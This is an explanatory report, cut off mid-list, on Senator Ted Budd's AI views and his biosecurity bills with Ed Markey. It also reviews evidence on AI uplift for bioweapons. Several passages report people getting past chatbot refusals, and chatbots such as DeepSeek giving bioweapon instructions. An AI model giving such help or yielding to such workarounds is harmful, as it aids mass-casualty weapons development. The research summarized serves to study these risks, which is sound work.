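# Ted Budd on AI-enabled biological threats and biosecurity legislation

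## Ted Budd's role in the Senate and his views on AI

Ted Budd is a Republican senator from North Carolina. Since 2023 he has worked with Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, on two bills about the risk that someone might misuse artificial intelligence (AI) to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The bills are largely about biosecurity, the effort to protect people from dangerous germs and toxins, whether an outbreak starts naturally, by accident or on purpose. One bill would have federal health officials assess the risk from AI, and the other would have them write a strategy to address it.

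Budd served in the House of Representatives from 2017 to 2023, when he moved to the Senate, and has a background in business and farming, according to *Ted Budd*, an interview by Cameron (2026) for Scientific American. He has said a good deal in public about AI, but very little of it concerns weapons.

### His committees

Senate committees do most of the detailed work on legislation, so a senator's committee seats affect which bills he can advance. When Budd and Markey introduced their first two bills in July 2023, Budd sat on the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which handles most public health legislation. His office listed it among his four committees for 2023 and 2024 in *Senator Ted Budd Receives Committee Assignments for 118th Congress*.

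Budd no longer sits on the Senate HELP Committee. The Heart Rhythm Society (2025), a medical association, reported on February 4, 2025 that he was one of three senators who had left the committee for the new Congress. The committee's November 2026 member list includes Markey but not Budd. A week after the society's notice, Budd and Markey reintroduced one of their bills. It went to the HELP Committee, where Budd, its lead sponsor, no longer had a vote.

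Budd's current committees deal with other aspects of AI. In *Senator Ted Budd Joins Intelligence Committee* (2025), his office announced that he would take the seat Marco Rubio had left to become secretary of state on the Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The announcement also listed his assignments to the Armed Services, Commerce and Small Business committees and the Joint Economic Committee. Within Armed Services, he sits on the subcommittees for cybersecurity and for emerging threats and capabilities, according to *Senator Budd Receives Armed Services Subcommittee Assignments for 119th Congress*.

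Budd's main platform on AI has been the Commerce Committee, where he chairs the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness. He used that position to hold hearings on AI in September 2025 and March 2026. He will lose the chair when the new Congress begins in January 2027, because committee chairs come from the majority party and Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 elections. Senate Democrats are already debating how to put guardrails on AI in the new Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

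### The health agencies and the path of a bill

Budd and Markey's bills use terms from federal health policy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the federal health department. Within it, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) leads on health emergencies such as pandemics and biological attacks. ASPR also refers to the agency this official runs.

Section 2802 of the Public Health Service Act, the main federal statute on public health, requires HHS to periodically write a National Health Security Strategy, its overall plan for health emergencies. Both of the senators' bills would amend that act. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) authorizes many of the emergency programs, and Congress has to renew it every few years. Its core authorities expired in 2023, the year the first two bills were introduced.

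Any senator can introduce a bill, so introduction alone means little. The Senate refers the bill to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing or schedule a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills never get a markup. A bill that does still needs floor time, a majority in the Senate, passage of the same text by the House, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

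As a shortcut, sponsors can try to add their text to a larger bill that Congress is likely to pass, such as a renewal of PAHPA or the annual defense bill. Every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends, so sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce theirs under a new number.

### Competition with China

In the two hearings and the Scientific American interview, Budd treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth and an area of competition with China. The September 2025 hearing was about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and its only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In his opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published in *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Budd described a Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 by steering state money to favored firms. He argued that such policies might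 have worked for electric cars and solar panels, but that AI changes too fast for their success to be certain. He trusted America's "free market, private sector led way of doing things".

By March 2026 Budd sounded more worried. In opening remarks that his office released as *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (2026), he noted research suggesting that American businesses can lag Asian and even European ones in adopting AI tools. He feared that China was well placed to spread AI quickly through its economy, partly because of its "top-down, command-and-control structure". Six months earlier he had presented central direction as a weakness. He did not explain how he reconciles the two positions, though they can be compatible, since inventing a technology and getting factories to use it are different problems.

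Budd's answer to China includes selling American AI abroad. Officials call the package the "AI stack", which Kratsios told him consists of chips, algorithms and the applications that run on them. At the same hearing, Budd asked what the United States would lose if other countries did not adopt its technology, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Kratsios replied that applications around the world would then depend on an adversary's models and chips.

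Budd expressed the same concern in April 2025, when he signed a letter on chip exports and the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, sorting countries into three tiers for purchases of American AI technology. According to *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025), the signers objected that only 18 countries had reached the top tier, while most others, including Israel, faced purchase limits and slow licensing. They warned that buyers in those countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. The Trump administration rescinded the rule on May 7, according to a senator's statement on the site Capitol Releases.

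The letter's signers asked for looser rules on chip sales to every country outside the bottom tier, which included China and which they described as "already rightly restricted". That one phrase, in a letter with several signers, is weak evidence of what limits Budd would support on sales to China.

He has also worked on domestic chip production, introducing a bill with Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, to clarify that factories in low Earth orbit qualify for federal semiconductor tax credits. His office presented the bill in *Budd, Bennet Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unlock U.S. Space-Based Chip Manufacturing* as a way to close a manufacturing gap with China.

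### Regulation

Budd wants lighter rules for AI, written by the federal government. In an opening statement in September 2025, he welcomed President Trump's decision to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said many had feared would suffocate startups with European-style regulation. He did not mention that the order had also told federal agencies to study how AI might help someone make biological weapons. He praised a proposal by Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, for a "regulatory sandbox". It would let a company request a two-year waiver from a federal rule that stood in its way, provided that the company took responsibility for limiting risks to health and consumers.

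In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Daily Caller News Foundation identified Thom Tillis, North Carolina's other Republican senator, as the only one who voted to keep the moratorium, so Budd voted to remove it.

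Three months later, at a bankers' convention in Charlotte, he called for federal law to override state AI laws. "We need federal preemption on anything that we do", he said, to avoid "a patchwork problem". He added that too much regulation could slow innovation and drive the development of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, out of the country (*Sen. Budd calls for federal preemption of AI regulation*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

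Budd's October remark does not necessarily mean he reversed his position after voting against the moratorium. The moratorium would have held back state laws before Congress had written national rules, and a senator can oppose that while wanting federal rules to prevail once they exist. Because 99 senators voted the same way, the vote is weak evidence of any one senator's reasons, and the October remark is a better guide to what Budd wants.

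### Energy, workers and data

Budd explained his views on AI most fully in the June 2026 interview. He told Cameron that AI depends on talent, computing power, data and energy, and that the United States was strong in computing power and data but risked falling behind in talent and energy. He said China has 3.5 terawatts of generating capacity, more than double the American figure. At the September hearing, he had asked Congress to reform construction permitting so that the country would not lose the AI race because of an electricity shortage.

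Budd is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs but acknowledges that many people are not. He told Cameron that he saw concern on his staff's faces when he showed them a monthly financial statement he had made with an AI tool. He thinks AI will take over repetitive tasks and leave people with better work, as long as they can retrain quickly. To support retraining, he pointed to his PELL Act, which he said became law in 2025. It opens Pell Grants, federal grants for students with limited means, to job training as short as eight weeks.

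Since the bills with Markey, Budd's own AI legislation has focused on data. On March 16, 2026, he and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, would write guidelines for putting government data into a form that AI developers can use. The White House science office would then have agencies follow them. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the bill also sets a one-year deadline for the guidelines, requires a review at least every two years, and specifically requires the federal weather and ocean agency to prepare its forecasting data.

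Budd reasons that AI systems are only as good as their data, and that the federal government holds more data than anyone else. He had raised the idea two weeks earlier at his March hearing, where a radiology industry witness told him that scans linked to patients' later outcomes would help developers learn, for instance, how often a quiet lung mass turns into cancer. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, on which both sponsors sit. As of May 2026, AIP's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act*, showed no action after the bill's introduction.

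### Biological and chemical threats

Budd has made two statements on AI and weapons. The first accompanied the pair of bills in July 2023. In it, Budd warned of "the real prospect of AI-generated threats like biological or chemical weapons" and said, "The federal government must not be caught flat-footed on these threats". The news site FedScoop quoted the statement at the time, and his office published the full text in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*.

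The second statement, in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), accompanied the bill's reintroduction in February 2025 and is nearly identical to the first. "The federal government must not" became "We cannot", and a phrase about leading the Senate disappeared. AI systems had improved a great deal in the nineteen months between the two, but nothing in the second statement shows whether Budd had come to think the danger was greater, smaller or closer.

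Both statements are only three sentences long and neither goes into detail. Budd said that the country "may face" such threats and should begin to prepare. He did not estimate how likely the threats are or say which kinds of AI system concern him or who he thinks might misuse them.

The bills don't conflict with Budd's views on regulation. Federal health officials would do the assessing and planning, so a senator who wants few rules for AI companies can still support the bills. Budd has not made that argument in either statement.

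In his later remarks, Budd discusses biology in terms of its benefits. In March 2026 he predicted that AI, combined with remotely operated automated laboratories, could make new drugs far easier to discover. In the Scientific American interview he named biotechnology as one of the fields where the United States must regain the lead from China, and he did not mention biological threats. That omission deserves little weight because the magazine edited the interview for length and none of the published questions was about the risks of AI.

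Budd did not mention two other subjects in either statement, in his opening remarks at the two hearings or in the interview. One is loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems might act against the wishes of the people running them. The other is whether AI companies should have safety duties of their own, such as testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it. He came closest in March 2026, when he said at the hearing, just after describing North Carolinians' worries about their jobs, their children and their communities, that senators should work together "to address potential harms".

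## What the two bills would require

Budd and Markey's two bills would assign duties only to federal health officials. The risk-assessment bill is the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), or S. 2399, which Markey sponsored with Budd. The strategy bill, which Budd sponsored with Markey, was S. 2346 in 2023 and S. 501 in 2025.

Both bills are short, and much of what they would require depends on whether a provision uses "shall" or "may". In a federal statute, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "may" leaves the choice to the official.

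### The risk-assessment bill

The risk-assessment bill would add one subsection to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which creates the ASPR position and lists its duties. One existing duty, as printed in the U.S. Code, is "threat awareness". ASPR must work with the heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), national intelligence, Homeland Security, Defense and other agencies to keep a current assessment of national security threats that could cause a public health emergency.

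The bill would make AI part of ASPR's threat-awareness duty. ASPR would therefore start with a working link to intelligence officials, who are more likely than health officials to know who is trying to build a weapon. ASPR could probably assess AI without a new law, since nothing in the duty excludes it, but the bill would require it to do so.

Under the new subsection, ASPR "shall conduct risk assessments" on whether advances in AI can be used to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons. The bill's two examples of AI are open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and large language models. The bill gives no reason for singling out open-source models, but a likely one is that a developer cannot recall a model, or add safeguards to it, once other people have their own copies.

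ASPR would have to consider both intentional development, such as a terrorist or government seeking a weapon, and unintentional development. The bill does not define unintentional development, but it would presumably include a scientist using an AI tool to redesign a virus for a medical purpose and accidentally making it more dangerous.

The AI bill's wording may narrow what it requires. Section 2811 already directs ASPR to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities to address threats" such as pandemic influenza. The AI bill uses nearly the same phrase, but its initiatives would "address whether" AI can be used to develop weapons. Read literally, the bill would require ASPR to determine whether AI can be used this way, but not to reduce any danger.

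In its summary of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, the Congressional Research Service (2023) interpreted the text more broadly, as also requiring ASPR to address the risks it found. The bill's long title supports this interpretation because it refers to addressing threats. But the long title is an unreliable guide, because it also covers "other emerging technology fields", which are not in the subsection.

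Even on the generous reading, ASPR would choose what to do. The existing influenza provision lists activities that ASPR's work "shall include", among them research on countermeasures and stockpiling. The AI bill has a list of two activities that ASPR's work "may include":

- regularly monitoring and researching biological risks that could cause sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies or global security
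- putting a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy

The word "regularly" applies only to the first option. ASPR would have no deadline for its first assessment or schedule for later ones.

Budd's and Markey's websites host different U.S. Senate drafts of the bill. The main section of the draft on Budd's site is headed "Regular assessment of emerging risks". The heading in the draft on Markey's site omits "regular" and matches the official text. The wording of the new subsection is otherwise the same, so the change has little legal effect. Still, someone who read only the draft on Budd's site could expect repeated assessments, which the bill would not guarantee.

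### The promised report to Congress

The risk-assessment bill does not require ASPR to issue a report, although two descriptions of it say otherwise. A July 2023 press release from the Office of Senator Ted Budd said the bill would direct ASPR to assess the risks "and report to Congress". *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, by the law firm Akin Gump (2023), also said ASPR would have to issue a report. Markey's release, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Senator Edward Markey, 2023), described comprehensive risk assessments but did not say there would be a report.

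Congress could still learn the results in two ways, one of which is the National Health Security Strategy. Section 2802, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires HHS to send that strategy to congressional committees every four years, starting in 2018. The latest edition, ASPR's *National Health Security Strategy 2023*, runs through 2026. If the risk-assessment bill had passed soon after its introduction, Congress might have waited about three years for the next edition, and ASPR could lawfully have omitted the summary.

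AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, mistakenly describes the summary as a requirement in its entry on the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*.

Members could also seek answers at a hearing. Section 2811 requires the head of ASPR to appear each fiscal year before the Senate HELP Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The suggested topics include ASPR's threat-awareness work, so members could ask about AI, in a closed session if the answers were sensitive. But a hearing is a poor substitute for written findings due by a set date, because either committee's chair can waive its hearing for the year and members would have to know what to ask.

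### The strategy bill

The *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require the secretary of HHS to send Congress a strategy for addressing misuse of AI that threatens national health security within 180 days of enactment. The 2023 version (U.S. Senate) has the same operative wording.

The secretary would first have to consult developers of medical countermeasures and people "with an understanding of artificial intelligence technologies". Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, tests and devices used against biological, chemical and similar threats. The second group could include company engineers, academics or government scientists. The bill does not specify how many people HHS should consult or whether it must follow their advice.

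The strategy would need five parts:

1. A framework for public health preparedness and response that would reduce the risks from misuse of AI.
2. The secretary's own duties and goals, with metrics for judging whether HHS has met them.
3. The gaps in public health capabilities that stand in the way of those goals.
4. Strategies for closing the gaps and strengthening emergency preparedness.
5. Strategies for reducing the risks of misuse themselves.

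The first four parts are mostly about readiness. The fifth comes closest to prevention and is the only one for which the bill lists specific dangers. HHS would have to cover the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, and the secretary could add other dangers.

That minimum list does not include chemical weapons, although both of Budd's press releases describe the strategy as dealing particularly with biological or chemical weapons, and his office cited research on chemical weapons design as a reason for the bill in 2025. The secretary could address AI-designed nerve agents in every part of the strategy if he or she considered them a threat to national health security, but leaving them out of the fifth part would still meet its minimum.

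The strategy bill's omission of chemical weapons mattered less in 2023, when the bill was accompanied by the risk-assessment bill, which names them. Only the strategy bill was reintroduced in 2025. As a result, accidents were no longer explicitly covered either, because the strategy bill refers to "misuse" and lacks the other bill's language about unintentional development.

HHS would have to give the strategy to the HELP Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees with jurisdiction, in a way that "does not compromise national security". HHS could therefore put sensitive details in a classified annex or a closed briefing, which makes sense because the strategy would list weaknesses in the country's defenses that an attacker could use. But the bill does not require a public version. Elsewhere in section 2811, Congress does require ASPR's yearly budget plan for countermeasures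 to be public as far as security allows.

The strategy bill would also add to ASPR's permanent duties. ASPR already provides "integrated policy coordination and strategic direction" for federal health responses under two national plans, one for emergencies in general and one for cyberattacks. The bill would add responses under the new AI strategy, so ASPR would coordinate the federal health response to an engineered outbreak if the strategy included one.

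Much of this design comes from a cybersecurity provision in a 2019 law that renewed the federal pandemic programs, *116th Congress Public Law 22* (U.S. Congress). That provision required HHS to write a strategy for cyber threats to public health and used nearly the same language about duties, metrics, gaps and ways to close them. It also had the same security clause and amended the same coordination duty. Budd's bill adds the consultation, the overall framework and the strategies for reducing misuse, and shortens the deadline from 18 months to 180 days.

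The table compares the two bills.

| | Risk-assessment bill | Strategy bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | S. 2399 (2023) | S. 2346 (2023), S. 501 (2025) |
| Who must act | ASPR | The HHS secretary; ASPR coordinates responses |
| Main task | Assess whether AI can be used to develop pathogens or weapons | Write a strategy for the risks of misuse |
| Deadline | None | 180 days after enactment |
| Later updates | No schedule | None required |
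| Weapons named | Biological and chemical | Biological |
| Definition of AI | None | Borrowed from a defense law for fiscal year 2019 |
| Required recipient | None | Congressional committees |
| New money authorized | None | None |
| Duties on AI developers | None | None |

### If S. 501 had become law at once

If S. 501 had become law on February 10, 2025, the day Budd introduced it, HHS would have had until August 9, 2025, to hold its consultations and deliver all five parts of the strategy to Congress.

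One danger the bill names is a virus designed to resist existing drugs. HHS would have had to set out its own role in preparing for such a virus and a way to measure success, perhaps the number of days a state laboratory needs to identify an unfamiliar pathogen. It would also have had to identify where laboratories, hospitals or drug supplies fell short, propose remedies, and explain how to reduce the risk of someone designing the virus.

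HHS could have met the deadline without testing any AI models or estimating how likely an attack was. It would not have had to buy vaccines, publish any of the strategy or carry out its own proposals. The bill has no penalty for a late or superficial strategy, so Congress would have had to enforce the requirement through its usual tools, such as hearings and control of the department's budget.

HHS would also not have had to revise the strategy after August 2025, although AI has changed a great deal since then. ASPR's new coordination duty, which was tied to the strategy, would still have continued indefinitely.

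If both bills had passed, HHS could have finished the strategy before ASPR finished, or even started, assessing the danger, because only the strategy has a deadline.

### Money and AI companies

Congress usually authorizes spending in one law and provides the money in another. Neither of Budd and Markey's bills authorizes spending. Agencies can often do new work with existing funds, and writing a strategy costs much less than stockpiling vaccines. By contrast, when Congress added the influenza provision to section 2811 in 2019, it authorized $250 million a year for five years.

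ASPR would have to do the new work with a budget that may shrink. In its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, ASPR asked for $3.3 billion, $355 million less than it received for 2026. When the strategy bill was reintroduced in 2025, Markey said it would prepare the government if "paired with robust federal investment in research". That investment would have to come from other legislation.

Neither bill would impose new obligations on AI companies. They would not have to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, restrict access to the models or give HHS the results of tests they had already run. HHS could consult a company's scientists while preparing the strategy, but the company could decline to answer. This could seriously limit ASPR's risk assessment, because developers often know more than outsiders about what their models can do.

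### Whether assessment and planning are enough

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed the risk-assessment bill in 2023 but also wanted binding controls. In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, testimony that followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the center asked Congress to commission a rapid risk assessment and to give HHS the authority and resources to regulate purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA. Buyers would have to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers.

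Someone with an AI-generated design for a virus still has to turn it into physical material, and one way to do that is to order genetic sequences. Screening those orders can block an attack at that stage, which an assessment cannot do. Neither of Budd and Markey's bills would give HHS power over the orders. HHS could recommend screening in the fifth part of its strategy, but Congress might have to pass another law to require it.

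In Markey's press release on the risk-assessment bill, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said that "identifying and addressing these potential risks early on" would protect both national security and public health. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, said the bill would make the country more resilient to engineered, accidental and natural biological threats. Neither man explained in his brief endorsement how an assessment would lead to action.

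HHS's experience with cybersecurity supports their argument. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2022 that HHS had not fully assessed the risks from internet-connected devices and industrial control systems in health care. As a result, HHS did not know what further protections the sector needed, which makes it easy for an agency to spend money on the wrong things.

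But that finding came almost two years after the deadline for the cybersecurity strategy that Congress ordered in 2019. Whatever HHS did in response, it still lacked a full assessment of those devices. Like the 2019 order, Budd's bill would require a strategy without guaranteeing the underlying analysis.

The case for the strategy bill is strongest on readiness, because hospitals need beds, laboratories need tests and patients need drugs whether or not an AI system helped create the germ. GAO recommended in 2026 that HHS collect and analyze information on the preparedness of states and other jurisdictions, including any gaps, and HHS agreed. The third part of the strategy would require similar information. HHS could identify gaps such as staff shortages at state laboratories without understanding how language models work.

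The risk-assessment bill would require more knowledge of AI. To judge whether a model gives someone real help in making a weapon, ASPR would need people who can test AI systems as well as people who understand biology. HHS works with AI, but largely as a user. According to Edwards (2025), the department's December 2025 AI strategy aims to expand the use of AI in health care, research and the agency's own operations. In *Goal 5*, ASPR lists the limited integration of AI among the problems facing biomedical research. Neither document proves that HHS lacks the expertise to study misuse, but using AI doesn't necessarily teach staff how to test it for dangerous abilities.

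Other proposals would assign that work to different organizations. Biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) advised a House committee that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should define which biological AI models pose risks to society. A proposal to renew the federal pandemic programs would have directed HHS to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to assess AI threats, according to AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407*.

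Such arrangements could work alongside Budd's bill, with AI specialists evaluating the models and HHS preparing for the consequences. The strategy bill's consultation requirement would allow this, but it does not mention CAISI or require HHS to work with any other agency.

Giving ASPR clear responsibility is risky because the agency's future has been uncertain. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. proposed merging it into the CDC. NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response* reports that two former ASPR employees and a former senior HHS official said his reorganization could fundamentally impede the agency's work. ASPR still had its own budget request for 2027, and in April 2026 the White House announced Sean Kaufman, an infectious disease specialist, as its nominee to lead the agency, according to ASTHO's *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026).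 A reorganization would matter more for the risk-assessment bill, which relies entirely on ASPR, than for the strategy bill, which makes the secretary responsible for meeting the deadline.

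## The evidence behind the bills and the response to them

Budd's press releases cite three pieces of evidence that AI could help someone develop a weapon: a study of toxic compounds, a classroom exercise with chatbots and, in 2025, a newspaper report about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. None of them measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other tools, such as a search engine. Researchers have since measured uplift in controlled trials and found large gains on computer-based problems and much smaller, uncertain ones in the laboratory.

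### The toxic-compound study

In both releases, Senator Ted Budd's office dated the compound study to 2019 and said it appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence. The description matches "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", by Fabio Urbina and three coauthors, which the journal published in 2022. The work grew out of a conference invitation that Urbina's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, received in 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, so the 2019 date is wrong. Budd's office did not mention in either release that the company is in Raleigh, North Carolina, Budd's home state.

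The company's software designs possible new drugs and normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic. For the study, the team had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, according to the part of the paper that Ekins reproduced in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

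The team never made or tested any of the molecules, and it had no comparison group of chemists working without AI. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the study showed how easily someone could redirect drug-design software, but not that the new molecules were toxic. Budd's office left out this distinction and described the compounds as "highly toxic".

Making such a compound is a separate problem. Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology said in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that it takes sophisticated chemistry and engineering expertise and is harder when nobody has studied the chemical before.

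### The MIT classroom exercise

Budd's office also cited a study "conducted by students" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which it said had found that chatbots can help people without laboratory training "to develop viruses". The study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), describes a more modest exercise, in which three groups of three or four non-scientists spent one hour asking chatbots how someone might obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and described in outline how to acquire them. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

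Nobody made anything in the exercise, and there was no comparison group working without chatbots. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise could not separate what the chatbots contributed from what was already easy to find. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, said it was still an open question whether chatbots taught such subjects better than search engines.

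Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits, calling their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and writing that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. But they thought the main obstacle was that scientists had not publicly identified many viruses likely to cause one, and they expected chatbots to make such viruses widely accessible once scientists did.

They recommended independent testing of AI models before release, removing dangerous research from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA, none of which the senators' bills would require.

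### The DeepSeek report

The third item was a Wall Street Journal article, *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (Schechner, 2025), reprinted by the Indian newspaper Mint. The article reported that the Journal and AI safety experts had tested DeepSeek's app and found it easier to lead into dangerous subjects than its leading American competitors. The model had basic safeguards but still gave the journalists instructions for a biological attack, according to a summary by Mezha (2025).

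The report tested safeguards by comparing one chatbot with others. It did not compare people using AI with people working without it, and a chatbot's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or hard to find elsewhere. The report is therefore weak evidence of uplift but better evidence that safeguards at a few American companies will not contain the problem, especially since anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The risk-assessment bill names open-source models of this kind.

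### Later tests of knowledge

AI models had overtaken most specialists on some written biology questions by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models also match or exceed experts on computer tasks that combine biology with software. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

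In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps beginners, which a model's own score does not show. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

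On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

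These are large effects, but nobody in the study did any laboratory work.

### Later tests of practical work

The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used versions of the models without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

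Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

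The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn beginners into capable virologists. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that the actual rates gave them only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial also left out difficulties a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process.

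Bad advice from the models explains part of the result, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct pieces. But when the SecureBio and RAND researchers checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

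That figure may overestimate how well beginners in general would do by hand, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. The finding still matters because better models can fix bad advice more easily than they can fix poor laboratory technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

Other laboratory studies have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025: an eight-person study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person pilot that leaned in AI's favor but was too small to be conclusive.

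The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But it also cites research showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Some laboratory work may also soon no longer require manual skill. In the ABC-Bench study, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a routine DNA procedure on a laboratory robot.

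### What AI developers report

AI companies have mostly tested whether their models help people plan. In 2025 Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, according to the list of studies in the Threshold Exceedance paper. Zhang and colleagues write that the trials concerned acquiring biological weapons and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They caution that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

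The AI company Reflection published one of the newest developer reports, the *Beam Model Technical Report*, in November 2026. Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either its Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The trial was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison can help Reflection judge whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how large that danger is.

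OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that fall, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons, and OpenAI suspended their accounts.

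In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of concerning biological research with Claude (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the users were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. The cases show that skilled people got around the company's safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can make an untrained person dangerous.

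### The National Academies' findings

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, is the closest thing to the assessment Budd and Markey wanted. The study began with a presidential executive order, according to the National Academies, which advise the government, and did not depend on either bill. It focuses on specialized tools trained on biological data rather than on chatbots.

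The study committee reached a different conclusion for each of three dangers:

- **Toxins:** Existing tools could design them, but any harm would probably be local.
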